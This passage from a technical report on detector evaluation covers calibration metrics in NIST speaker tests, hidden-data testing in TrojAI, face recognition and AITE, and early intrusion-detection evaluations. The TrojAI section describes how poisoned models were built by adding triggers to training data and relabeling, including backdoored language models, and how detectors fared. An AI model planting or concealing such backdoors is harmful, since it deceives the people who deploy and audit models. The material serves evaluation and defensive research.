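| Correct | 19.7% | 0.08% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 too high | 8.8% | 0.40% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 too high | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.60 | 0.28 |
| 4 too low | 56% | 0.002% | 0.56 | 0.28 |

When its scores are 4 too high, the detector is worse than having none, since rejecting every trial gives a cost of 1. Yet the trials are in the same order in all four rows, so the DET curve, the equal error rate (2.3%) and the area under the ROC curve are also the same, and those measures alone can't distinguish the four detectors.

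When targets are rare, overstating the evidence raises the cost far more than understating it. Scores that are too low push the cost toward 1 at worst, because the system ends up rejecting everything, while scores that are too high push it toward 99.

Brümmer and de Villiers make the comparison with 1 a general test of calibration. If the likelihood ratios are well enough calibrated, using them can't be worse on average than ignoring them, at any prior and any costs. A normalized cost above 1 therefore proves that the scores are badly calibrated at that operating point, even if the DET curve is good.

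### C_llr: one number for all operating points

A score should work for users with different values of β, so it makes sense to measure it across all of them. The usual measure is C_llr, the cost of the log-likelihood ratio:

$$C_{llr} = \frac12\left[\frac{1}{N_{target}}\sum_{\text{targets}}\log_2\!\left(1+e^{-\ell}\right)+\frac{1}{N_{non}}\sum_{\text{non-targets}}\log_2\!\left(1+e^{\ell}\right)\right]$$

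A detector that always outputs 0 gets a C_llr of 1, and lower is better. The penalty grows as the detector becomes more confident in a wrong answer. A target with a score of 5 adds 0.01 to the sum over targets, one with a score of 0 adds 1, and one with a score of −5 adds 7.2.

The formula looks unrelated to error rates, but it comes from adding them up. Take equal error costs and let the threshold η run over every possible value. The prior that goes with threshold η is $1/(1+e^{\eta})$. A target with score $\ell$ counts as a miss at every threshold above $\ell$, and each of those misses has the prior as its weight. The total is

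$$\int_{\ell}^{\infty}\frac{d\eta}{1+e^{\eta}} = \ln\!\left(1+e^{-\ell}\right)$$

which is the target term, apart from the base of the logarithm. The same argument for false alarms gives the other term. Brümmer (2010), in *Measuring, refining and calibrating speaker and language information extracted from speech*, shows that C_llr can also be read as a true average. In that version the prior stays at one half, and the balance between the two error costs varies from one extreme to the other.

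C_llr splits into a discrimination part and a calibration part. The discrimination part is the lowest C_llr that rescaling the scores can achieve on the test data without changing the order of the trials. It reflects how well the scores separate targets from non-targets. The calibration part is the difference between the original C_llr and this minimum. The order must stay fixed because, as Brümmer notes, an evaluator who allowed any transformation could map every score to its correct answer, and would then attribute the entire loss to calibration.

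In the example, the correct scores have a C_llr of 0.087, all of it discrimination loss. C_llr rises to 0.139 when the scores are 2 too high and to 0.315 when they are 4 too high. That is still well below 1, even though a detector with scores 4 too high is worse than no detector at β = 99. Scores 4 too low also give a C_llr of 0.315, but their detection cost at β = 99 is about a third of the cost for scores 4 too high. C_llr is the same for both errors because it also covers operating points where targets are common, and scores that are too low do more harm at those points.

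NIST saw a related problem in 2012. Most non-target scores are so low that every system rejects them correctly, yet they strongly influence C_llr. NIST proposed a variant limited to the region where the miss rate exceeds 10%, so that the measure would better reflect performance at low false-alarm rates. The 2016 plan kept the ordinary C_llr as an optional alternative metric, and the 2024 plan doesn't include it. For a user who knows β even roughly, the actual cost near that β is a better guide than C_llr.

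### How teams calibrate

Few detectors produce log-likelihood ratios directly, so teams use a calibration set of labeled trials to train a function that converts raw scores into them.

Logistic regression, a common choice, fits a straight line, $\ell = a + b\,s$, using the $a$ and $b$ that minimize a quantity very similar to C_llr on the calibration set. If the raw scores were right except for being 2 too high, the fit would give roughly $a = -2$ and $b = 1$. Teams also use logistic regression to combine several detectors, giving each its own weight $b$ and adding the weighted scores.

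Isotonic regression assumes only that the function never falls. It sorts the trials by score and pools neighbors that are out of order. Suppose six trials, from lowest to highest score, are non-target, non-target, target, non-target, target, target. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method pools them into one block that is half targets. The set contains equal numbers of targets and non-targets, so that block gets a log-likelihood ratio of 0. The two trials below it get minus infinity, and the two above it get plus infinity.

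No other non-decreasing function does better than this method on the calibration set at any operating point, so evaluators use it to find minimum costs. But its infinite outputs are a danger on new data, where one high-scoring non-target would make C_llr infinite. Brümmer and de Villiers found that logistic regression usually did better on independent test data.

A team can also model the distributions of target and non-target scores and take their ratio. Cumani and colleagues compared this with logistic regression on the 2024 data. One of their best classifiers had a minimum cost of 0.397 and a minimum C_llr of 0.195. Logistic regression weighted for a prior of 1% gave an actual cost of 0.398 and a C_llr of 0.230, while modeling the distributions gave 0.401 and 0.203. The regression was nearly perfectly calibrated at NIST's operating points but less well calibrated elsewhere. When they weighted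 it for a prior of 10% instead, the actual cost rose to 0.432. NIST's metric favors the regression weighted for 1%, though a user with some other β would probably prefer modeling the distributions.

### What the change of 2010 did

When NIST changed the operating point, the correct threshold for a log-likelihood ratio rose from 2.29 to 6.91. This caused problems for systems that teams had tuned to the old operating point, because scores that were well calibrated near 2.29 could easily be poorly calibrated near 6.91.

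Suppose the example detector's scores are all twice what they should be, so that a true 3 comes out as 6. Its team notices too many false alarms at the old operating point and subtracts 2.29 from every score. The detector's cost at β = 9.9 is now 0.13, the lowest possible. At β = 999, however, its cost is 1.01, while correct scores would give 0.49. The gap remains because subtracting a constant corrects the scores at only one threshold and leaves their scale wrong.

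According to Brümmer and de Villiers, participants at first did not know how to calibrate for the new point, partly because their calibration sets, like the test itself, had too few non-target trials. Brümmer and de Villiers plot the performance on the 2010 data of two Brno systems calibrated on the 2008 data. One was well calibrated and the other badly, although both used the same general technique.

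They also proposed a plot that shows such problems. It draws the normalized actual and minimum costs over a wide range of β, with a horizontal line at 1, and marks where the number of errors of either kind drops below 30. A reader can see where a detector is trustworthy, where it is worse than having no detector, and where the test is too small to judge it.

Moving the operating point so far was disruptive, but Brümmer, who credits Doddington with the "crazy idea", writes that it showed "our recognizers could do more than we believed possible".

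### When the language, channel or source changes

Calibration learned on one set of recordings often fails on another. Brümmer defines calibration as a property of a detector and a database together, so a detector that is well calibrated on one database can be badly calibrated on another.

For example, one of the Johns Hopkins and MIT systems had an actual cost of 0.686 on the 2024 test against a minimum of 0.671, so its threshold was almost optimal. On development data from 2021, its minimum cost was only 0.453, which means it could separate those trials more easily, but its actual cost was 1.715, worse than rejecting every trial. Villalba and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the languages differed. Both datasets included English, along with Mandarin and Cantonese in 2021 and Tunisian Arabic and French in 2024.

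The same team had trouble calibrating for 2024 even with data meant to match the test. The development set had only 20 speakers, and the team needed them both to adapt its systems to Tunisian speech and to calibrate the scores. It first tried adapting the system to all 20 speakers and calibrating on scores for those same speakers. It also tried splitting them into two groups of ten, adapting on one group and computing scores on the other, so that no speaker served both purposes. Calibrations learned on one set of scores did not work well on the others. The team was unsure which to trust, so it submitted a mixture.

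After the evaluation it worked out what each choice would have cost for its best single system:

| Calibration data | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers the system had adapted to | 0.379 | 1.04 |
| Mixture, as submitted | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Separate speakers | 0.374 | 0.395 |

The minimum cost hardly changes, so all three have practically the same DET curve. Calibration fails in the first row because the system separated speakers it was trained on unusually well, with an equal error rate of 2.6%, compared with 4.4% in the test. Calibrating on such scores makes a system overconfident. Calibrating any detector on examples from its own training data carries the same risk.

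Cumani and colleagues found that scores from telephone calls and from video had different distributions, so no single threshold suited both. They calibrated each combination of sources separately, using 2021 data. For one classifier with the common training data, this lowered even the minimum cost, from 0.606 to 0.572, because it put all the trials on one scale. A standard form of score normalization raised it to 0.720. But the 2021 calibration wasn't enough for the languages of 2024, so the team had to add another step trained on the 2024 development set.

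NIST computes the minimum cost with one threshold for all partitions, which hides some of this. A detector whose scores run high for men and low for women has a high minimum cost, so the gap between its actual and minimum costs stays small. The recalibrated Johns Hopkins and MIT voice system, with the common training data, had an actual cost of 0.541 and a minimum of 0.530, which suggests a calibration loss of 0.011. With a separate threshold for each sex, the minimum would have been 0.517 for men and 0.471 for women, or 0.494 on average. Measured against that average, the loss is 0.047, more than four times as large.

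Calibrating by condition works only if the detector can identify the condition. *AMECxSV* (2026), which calibrates speaker scores across languages, needs each recording's duration and its actual or predicted language at the time of use. On short recordings, it improves C_llr but leaves the equal error rate unchanged, as expected from a change that mostly affects calibration.

Often nobody has labeled data for the new condition. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026) tests detectors of synthetic speech in 66 languages, giving each detector one fixed threshold set on outside benchmarks, because choosing a threshold per language would require labeled recordings in that language, which this kind of test assumes are missing. An operator also lacks labeled data when it expands into a new market or when its chatbot monitor receives a new kind of traffic.

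### Users whose priors are unknown

The developer of a detector usually doesn't know how common targets will be for each user, or how serious errors will be for them. Evaluators can still reasonably ask for log-likelihood ratios, because these describe only the evidence and each user can add a prior. Forensic work depends on this division of labor, since an expert can report how strongly a recording supports a match while the court weighs the other evidence. *Likelihood Ratio Calibration in a Transparent and Testable Forensic Speaker Recognition Framework* (Ramos-Castro, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and Ortega-Garcia, 2006) connects calibrated ratios with growing demands that forensic methods be open to testing.

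A developer can also report a worst-case error rate. Brümmer and de Villiers prove that the equal error rate, computed in a suitable way, is the highest overall error rate that a perfectly calibrated detector can have at any prior, if the user knows that prior and sets the threshold accordingly. For the example detector, this is 2.3%. The equal error rate is still a poor way to rank detectors for rare targets.

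However, no detector can make up for a user's wrong prior. Setting the threshold 2 too low has the same effect as scores that are 2 too high. With equal error costs, a user who believes that 7% of trials are targets when the true share is 1% makes almost exactly that mistake, which raises the cost from 0.28 to 0.49. If the user believes the share is 35%, the cost reaches 1.6. A user who is unsure of the prior by a factor of ten is unsure of the threshold by about 2.3, so calibrating the detector's scores to within 0.1 would help that user little.

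A developer also can't promise likelihood ratios that hold for every population of non-targets. The denominator of the ratio is the probability of the evidence among non-targets, which depends on who they are. If a user's non-targets are so unlike the targets that a given raw score is ten times rarer among them than among the non-targets in the calibration set, the correct log-likelihood ratio for that score is 2.3 higher. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior, so the user can't fix this error by adjusting β. Only labeled non-targets from the user's setting would reveal it, and by the rule of 30 the user would need tens of thousands of them at β = 99.

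## TrojAI, face recognition and AITE: testing on data that participants never see

Teams in the speaker evaluations hold the test recordings, so NIST has to trust them not to listen. In several other NIST tests, participants never receive the test data, so NIST doesn't have to trust them as much.

### Three degrees of secrecy

The speaker evaluations use the simplest method: sending out the test data without labels. This works fairly well for speech, since nobody could label millions of pairs of recordings by ear in a few weeks. It would work badly for chatbot monitors because a person can judge most requests in about ten seconds, so one cheating participant could label 5,000 of them in about 14 hours. The organizer would also need new requests for each evaluation, because any team could train on the old ones.

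With a live leaderboard, participants still hold the unlabeled data, but they can submit scores many times and quickly see how each attempt did. Greenberg, Bansé and colleagues (2014), in *The NIST 2014 Speaker Recognition i-vector Machine Learning Challenge*, describe a contest that NIST ran this way, entirely online. Participants received each recording as an i-vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarizes the voice, so they needed no audio software and could not listen to the recordings. The challenge drew about twice as many participants as the 2012 evaluation and nearly a hundred times as many systems, and the leading system beat NIST's baseline by about 38%. A 2019 challenge on telephone speech drew 1,347 submissions from 67 organizations, an average of about 20 each.

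A team that keeps the best-scoring of 20 attempts is partly selecting for luck. In both challenges, NIST therefore split the hidden trials into a progress set, which it used for the leaderboard, and a final set, which it scored only at the end. A team's luck on the progress set does not carry over to the final set. The split makes the final result slightly less precise. If an organizer puts 30% of independent trials into the progress set, the error bars on the final result are $1/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 1.2, times as wide as they would be with all the trials.

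Calibration problems persist even with a leaderboard. NIST released no development set for its 2020 telephone challenge and ranked 33 teams by actual cost. The team with the lowest equal error rate (2.33%) came eighth. Another team came 27th with an actual cost of 0.934, but its minimum cost of 0.207 would have put it 20th. Five teams had actual costs of 1 or more, so they did no better than a system that rejects everyone.

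The strictest arrangement is to keep the test data on the evaluator's machines and run participants' software there. TrojAI, a US government program on tampered AI models, worked this way. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), explains that if participants had received the test set, they could have intervened by hand or even solved the problem themselves, when the aim was an automatic detector.

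### How NIST built the TrojAI trials

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that someone has trained into a model. A traffic-sign classifier with a trojan might pass every ordinary test but misread a stop sign that carries a certain small pattern, called the trigger. TrojAI was meant to find out whether a buyer who receives a finished model without its training data can detect a trojan in it.

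Each trial was an entire AI model, either poisoned (a target trial) or clean (a non-target trial), and the detector had to output the probability that the model was poisoned. NIST and its partners made the models, so they knew which ones were poisoned. To poison an image classifier, they added a trigger to some of the training pictures, changed the labels of those pictures and trained the model on the result. To poison a classifier of PDF files, they set between 3 and 30 of a file's most informative features to chosen values and left the labels unchanged.

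NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds from June 2020 to December 2024, not counting round zero. They covered images, text, malware detection, game-playing agents and, near the end, large language models. The rounds used 19,264 models in total, about half of them poisoned. NIST trained another 28,235 that were surplus or not accurate enough to use.

The models' accuracy mattered because a badly trained clean model can look poisoned. If a classifier often mistakes one kind of sign for another, a detector may find a "trigger" that nobody put there. Even accurate models have weak spots that behave like trojans, and such false alarms were a problem throughout the program.

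The way NIST trained the models could also reveal which ones contained trojans. Where it could, NIST trained each model from scratch with a different random starting point. When it instead made many models by modifying one public model, detection became much easier, because a detector could compare each model with the original and look for odd changes. NIST had to use this second method for language models, since training them from scratch would have cost too much.

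Trials like these take a lot of computing time. According to Reese and colleagues, even a simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a high-end graphics processor. The 1,583 models in the February 2021 round would have needed roughly 8,000 to 16,000 hours at that rate. This is why TrojAI's hidden test sets contained tens or hundreds of trials, while the speaker evaluations had millions.

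### From upload to score

In most rounds, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set with its answers and kept the test and holdout sets private. A team packaged its detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and uploaded it to a shared drive. NIST's server checked the drive about every ten minutes, copied each new container to a virtual machine without a network connection, and ran it on the test models. The score then appeared on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours.

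Research code often runs only when its author is there to fix it, so NIST also provided a small server where teams could test their containers on a few public models. To receive official results, a container needed both a working detector and the ability to retrain it on a new set of similar models, so that it would stay useful after the round.

The score was the cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model the probability $p$ of being poisoned, its loss on that model is

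$$-\ln p \ \text{ if the model is poisoned}, \qquad -\ln(1-p) \ \text{ if it is clean}$$

and the cross-entropy is the average loss. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets $\ln 2 = 0.693$. NIST set the target for the early rounds at half of that, about 0.3465, which a detector would just reach by always giving the right answer a probability of 71%. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, cross-entropy is the same measure as C_llr from the speaker evaluations, multiplied by $\ln 2$. The target is then a C_llr of 0.5.

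Like C_llr, cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a detector is right about 95 of 100 models and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9999. Each of its five errors adds a loss of 9.2, so its average cross-entropy is 0.46 and it misses the target. A less accurate detector that is right about 90 models, but gives its answers a probability of 0.9, scores 0.33 and passes. Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities so that none came too close to 0 or 1. Clipping the first detector's probabilities to 0.95 would lower its score to 0.20 without changing any of its decisions.

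TrojAI eventually made the area under the ROC curve its main measure, because Reese and colleagues thought teams were spending too much effort on calibration and wanted to reward the ability to tell poisoned models from clean ones. NIST's speaker evaluations had moved in the opposite direction. TrojAI's choice makes sense for early research, but it hides poor calibration, which matters to a buyer who has one suspicious model, nothing to rank it against, and therefore needs an accurate probability. In an August 2023 round on game-playing agents, six detectors from the team Perspecta had an almost perfect average area of 0.999 and an average cross-entropy of 0.448. They ranked nearly every poisoned model above the clean ones, but their probabilities were too inaccurate to meet the old target.

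### What the holdout set showed

NIST used the holdout set to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. It closed the first round in August 2020 and ran every container that had met the target on 100 models that no submission had touched. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the results:

| Team | Cross-entropy on the holdout set (95% interval) | Area under ROC curve |
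|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, first container | 0.22 ± 0.10 | 0.97 |
| IceTorch, second container | 0.23 ± 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Perspecta | 0.28 ± 0.12 | 0.92 |
| trojaicy | 0.40 ± 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.41 ± 0.13 | 0.89 |

NIST concluded that participants had not collectively over-fitted the test set, since several teams had beaten the target again. That conclusion is reasonable, but two of the four teams missed a target they had met on the leaderboard. Both misses are small enough to be chance. Allowing for chance in the same way, only IceTorch clearly beat the target, because Perspecta's interval includes it. With 100 models, the holdout set was large enough to reveal gross over-fitting but not a moderate amount.

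A later analysis of the February 2021 round used more data, with 288 models in each hidden set. NIST reran detectors on the training, test and holdout models. Many did better on the training models than on either hidden set, so they had over-fitted to the training models. But they did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, which suggests that the leaderboard had revealed little about the test set. The 12-hour limit and the single score per submission probably helped to limit what it revealed.

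Over-specialization was a bigger problem. The second, third and fourth rounds all used image classifiers and came within about six months of each other, so NIST could run each round's detectors on the other rounds' models. One team built its detectors for the third round, and they did well on that round but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's detectors became more general with each round. A holdout set drawn from the same round can't reveal over-specialization, because its models were made in the same way.

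The later rounds on language models had no holdout set at all, so NIST could not repeat the check there.

### Results by round

In their analysis of the rounds, Reese and colleagues counted a detector as good if its cross-entropy was below 0.5 and its area under the ROC curve was at least 0.85. The number of teams with such a detector roughly indicates how hard each round was. The last column averages only the good detectors, so it can't fall below 0.85.

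| Round | Task of the tested models | Hidden test models | Teams with a good detector | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 2 | 0.90 |
| May 2021 | Finding names in text | 384 | 2 | 0.90 |
| January 2022 | Mixed language tasks | 420 | 4 | 0.88 |
| August 2022 | Locating objects in images | 144 | 10 | 0.91 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 216 | 6 | 0.92 |
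| December 2022 | Spotting malicious PDF files | 120 | 10 | 0.95 |
| February 2023 | Locating objects in images | 185 | 1 | 0.90 |
| August 2023 | Steering an agent in a simulated world | 296 | 5 | 0.99 |
| November 2023 | Spotting malicious Android apps | 120 | 5 | 0.95 |
| March 2024 | Spotting botnet traffic | 48 | 0 | – |
| August 2024 | Identifying how malware was packed | 462 | 0 | – |
| October 2024 | Following instructions (language models) | 136 | 0 | – |

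Detectors did not improve steadily. Ten teams succeeded in the first round on object detection, but only one did in the second, six months later. Teams also had to do substantial work to adapt a method to each new kind of model.

Within a round, results also varied widely by type of trigger. The good detectors of January 2022 classified 86% of models correctly when one kind of phrase trigger was excluded, but they detected only 32% of the models with that trigger. An average area of 0.88 does not show this difference.

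The two main rounds on language models had opposite results. In April 2024 four teams reached a perfect area under the ROC curve of 1.0, but the hidden test set had only 12 models. If half of them were clean, a detector that flagged none of the six clean models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 39%. NIST then tried these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result fell to roughly the level of guessing. In October 2024 every detector had an area below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0, which is worse than the 0.69 a detector would get by answering 0.5 every time.

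The March 2021 round, on text sentiment, failed because of the test itself. Teams solved it immediately, and some models that NIST had labeled clean turned out to be poisoned. NIST left the round out of its later analysis.

Reese and colleagues consider hidden data and containers crucial to the program because they allowed NIST to test detectors on kinds of triggers and models the teams had never seen. They also report that good reference models became harder to make as models grew, that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining one team's own, and that outside researchers took part less than hoped. They consider the problem of trojans in large language models unsolved. On its *Results* page, NIST warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset it was measured on and does not measure a detector's general quality.

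### Face recognition on operational photographs

NIST runs its face recognition test continuously rather than in rounds. Developers submit compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing the source code, and NIST adds the results to a report that it updates every few months. Unlike in the speaker evaluations, NIST names the developers, and they advertise their rankings.

Many of the photographs come from real operations. NIST (2021) describes sets in which the software must match a picture from an airport immigration lane, or from a kiosk for registered travelers, against formal portraits. For another 2021 test, which simulated airport boarding, NIST made up 567 flights of 420 people each, with everyone on a flight holding travel documents from the same region, and searched them with 132,931 photographs of actual departing travelers. NIST could not reconstruct real flights because the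 photographs came without times, places or camera details. Such pictures have the bad light and odd angles that a laboratory would have to imitate. A government could hardly send them to dozens of companies, so testing with them depends on sequestration.

When NIST tests how well software decides whether two pictures show the same person, it fixes the false-match rate, which is the false-alarm rate for pairs of faces, and reports the share of genuine pairs that the software misses. It does not combine the two errors into a single score. ROC (2025), an American developer, cites its miss rates on visa and border photographs at a false-match rate of one in a million.

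A buyer can understand such a number without knowing anyone's β. But like minimum cost, it depends on a threshold that the evaluator finds using the labels.

By the rule of 30, measuring a rate of one in a million takes 30 million pairs of different people. About 7,750 people are enough to form that many pairs.

Rankings depend on the type of photograph. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in the March 2026 update, ROC's new software had the fourth-lowest miss rate on pairs of mugshots but ranked 14th when one of the faces was turned at least 45 degrees away from the camera.

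### Detecting masks, prints and replays

A person can try to fool a face recognition system by holding a printed photograph up to the camera, replaying a video on a screen or wearing a mask. These are called presentation attacks. A detector for them is a safeguard much like a chatbot monitor, in that it should stop the rare attacker without turning away too many honest users.

In 2023, NIST published its first test of such detectors in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, by Ngan, Grother and Hom. The test covered passive software, which analyzes only the image, without asking the user to blink or turn. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, NIST tested 82 algorithms. It did not tell developers beforehand which types of attack it would use, so they could not tune their software to the particular masks and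 prints in the test.

Results differed greatly by type of attack. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that an algorithm from ID R&D had a miss rate near zero on printed photographs and screen replays. Realistic silicone masks were much harder. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports a claim by another developer, Alice, that only three algorithms kept their false-alarm rate on genuine users below 5% in that test. Alice regards 5% as the highest rate a working product can tolerate. Both accounts come from companies that did well, so they describe the top of the field.

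NIST scored the algorithms at two operating points, one for uses that prioritize convenience and one for uses that prioritize security. A bank that opens accounts online mostly faces printed photos and screen replays, and it needs to avoid annoying its customers with false alarms. A guarded building may accept more false alarms to stop attackers wearing masks.

As in TrojAI, combining several algorithms improved detection, presumably because they made different mistakes. It is harder to keep the attack types secret for a second test. Once the results are out, developers know that silicone masks are their weak point, so a second test with the same masks would be a weaker measure of how their algorithms handle an unfamiliar attack.

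### AITE, the testbed that opened in 2026

TrojAI and the face tests each needed their own data and software. In July 2026 NIST opened a general testbed, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which runs AI models on hidden data from many fields. NIST (2026) hopes AITE will eventually hold hundreds of datasets and tasks.

AITE has two kinds of participants. A data provider contributes an unpublished dataset and a task, and learns how well leading models do the task. A model provider contributes a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. Neither has to organize a test, and model providers can't train on the test data because they never get it. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for material that is sensitive but not classified.

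NIST plans to expand in four phases. In the first, it will accept very few outside tests and models while it works out its procedures. In the second, it will add a small number and focus on new kinds of tasks. It will add many in the third, then keep growing and adapt to new needs in the fourth. NIST has set no dates because the timing depends on its capacity and on how many people take part.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tasks, all of which give a model images and text and ask for an answer in text. In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one model, an openly available one from fall 2025 that NIST calls Example Model 1:

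| Task | Trials | Measure | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from a measurement whether a tiny electronic device holds one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Decide whether a list of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

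The model did significantly worse on the genetic task than if it had always given the same answer, which would produce an average error rate of exactly 0.5. On quantum dots, it may have done no better than a fixed answer. If NIST averages the squared error over the three possible states, as is usual, a model that always gave each state a probability of one third would score at most 0.22.

The third result is harder to judge. NIST weights the two error rates in this task, as it does in the speaker evaluations, but the results table omits both the weights and the cost of a blind policy. Without them, a raw cost of 0.069 could be excellent or worthless. The interval is also wide, extending more than half the value on either side, even with 3,000 trials.

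None of the three tasks concerns safeguards, but the design would suit them because a company or agency could contribute a confidential collection of attacks on chatbots without making it public. NIST names natural language processing as a theme for later tasks. It also publishes the names of the organizations that submit models, which could put off a vendor that is unsure of its monitor. For now, NIST warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new data.

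### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't inspect hidden labels, and a few wrong labels can greatly distort the measured false-alarm rate when false alarms are rare. Suppose a test has 60,000 harmless requests and a monitor wrongly flags 30 of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. If the organizer has also mislabeled 30 harmful requests as harmless, and the monitor correctly flags those too, its measured rate doubles to 0.1%. As monitors improve, labeling mistakes make up a larger share of their apparent errors. If the labels were public, participants would find these mistakes by reading through their monitors' false alarms.

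As a partial remedy, NIST arranged to publish TrojAI's test and holdout models after the first round, so anyone could check the labels or rerun the results. Published data can't serve as a hidden test again, so an organizer can do this only if it can afford replacements. Photographs of real travelers can't be published this way, and publishing a collection of working attacks on chatbots could help attackers.

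Participants must trust the host with software that may be their main commercial asset, and they cannot see why it fails. A TrojAI team whose container crashed had to upload a new one, then wait for the server to detect it and produce a log. NIST also took a risk by running outsiders' programs on government computers. It required each team to name a contact at its institution and isolated the containers from each other and from the internet.

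Some chatbot monitors send each request to a large model on the vendor's servers, so they can't work on a machine isolated from the network. Either the vendor has to give the evaluator a copy of the model, or the evaluator has to send the hidden requests to the vendor and trust it not to keep them.

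## Intrusion detection and spam filtering: two early tests against adversaries

A detector test needs harmless items as well as attacks, and realistic harmless items are often private. An organization can't hand its network traffic or its employees' mail to dozens of research groups. In 1998 MIT Lincoln Laboratory built an artificial network with artificial users so that it could share the traffic. From 2005 NIST's spam track instead left some of its real mail with the owners and asked participants to send in their filters.

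### A simulated air base

An intrusion detection system watches a network or computer and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding several of these systems and paid Lincoln Laboratory to compare them. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues write in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that the tests were meant to play the role in intrusion detection that DARPA's earlier evaluations had played in speech recognition.

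The organizers first considered recording a real network, but that would have exposed private information, and running attacks on it could have damaged working machines. Removing the private details from recorded traffic would have meant examining every email, file transfer and web session. They therefore simulated a small Air Force base. Programs imitated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, browsed copies of public websites and logged in to remote computers. Modified software made a few machines look like thousands. The text of some emails was generated using word-pair statistics from about 10,000 real messages.

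Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labeled, then two weeks without labels. They ran their own systems and returned a score for each connection (one exchange between two computers, such as the delivery of an email) that looked like part of an attack. The two test weeks contained 120 attacks in four classes:

| Class | What the attacker does | Attacks in the test | Best detection rate |
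|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Scans the network for weak points | 17 | About 97% |
| Denial of service | Overloads or crashes a machine or service | 43 | 65% |
| User to root | Turns an ordinary account into full control | 38 | 60–70% |
| Remote to local | Gains access without having an account | 22 | Below 35% |

Each attack counted once, however much traffic it produced. For break-ins, a system got full credit if it flagged any of the attack's connections. For probes and denial of service, it got credit for the share of the attack's packets that it flagged. Without this rule, a few floods would have decided the result, since one flood in the training data accounted for most of the roughly 528,000 packets of one type in a single day.

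The organizers counted false alarms per day and compared systems mainly at 10 a day. They considered a system with hundreds a day almost unusable, because analysts would stop trusting it. The simulated base had about 66,000 normal connections a day, so 10 false alarms correspond to a rate of 0.015%.

The best system found about 75% of all attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. But the systems mostly found old attacks, those that had also appeared in the training data. In each class, the top two systems detected on average between 63% and 93% of the old attacks. They detected fewer than 25% of the new attacks in two classes, denial of service and remote to local. One new attack sent roughly 10,000 identical emails to one user within seconds, and almost every system missed it. New probes and new user-to-root attacks resembled the old ones, and detection rates for them did not fall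 significantly.

*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the second evaluation, which tested 18 systems from eight sites against more than 200 attacks of 58 types. It focused on new attacks, only a few of which had examples in the training data. Participants now submitted alerts instead of scoring connections. Each alert gave a time, a target machine and a score, and it counted as a hit if it named the right machine within a minute of the attack. At 10 false alarms a day, the best system in each class detected on average 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones. All 18 systems missed every instance of ten attack types.

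The organizers also disguised some old attacks. In 1998, disguising attacks had made no significant difference overall, partly because the training data included disguised examples. For 1999, the organizers designed the disguises to evade the network-based systems they had tested the year before, and those systems did much worse. Some, for example, had rules that detected only fast scans, so they missed slower ones. Systems that read the attacked computer's audit log still caught the disguised user-to-root attacks.

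### McHugh's critique

In November 2000, John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University published *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a long critique of both evaluations, mostly about their false-alarm results. False alarms come from the background traffic, so the organizers needed evidence that their artificial traffic would trigger about as many false alarms as real traffic would. McHugh found no such evidence in the published record. Real networks carry a lot of odd but innocent traffic, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and he found no sign that the simulation included any.

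The simulated base also carried very little traffic. On the four days McHugh checked, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. He estimated that links carrying megabits per second might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day, so ten a day would become 100 to 1,000.

The unit is a problem as well as the traffic. An ordinary ROC curve plots one proportion against another, but Lincoln Laboratory put false alarms per day on the horizontal axis. If someone replayed ten days of traffic in one day, a system could make the same decisions and still appear to have ten times as many false alarms. McHugh traced this form of the curve to a company that built word-spotting systems in the 1970s. Its military customer knew how many alarms an operator could handle, so the measure reflected the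 operator's capacity rather than any property of the speech.

The right denominator for a false alarm rate isn't obvious, however, because systems differ in how much data they use for each decision. One system judges each packet, another each connection, and a third several connections together. McHugh argued that the right unit is the data a system uses to make one decision, so it can differ between systems. DARPA had set a goal of 0.1% for false alarms without settling what it was a percentage of. At 66,000 connections a day, that goal allows 66 false alarms, but at a million packets a day it allows 1,000.

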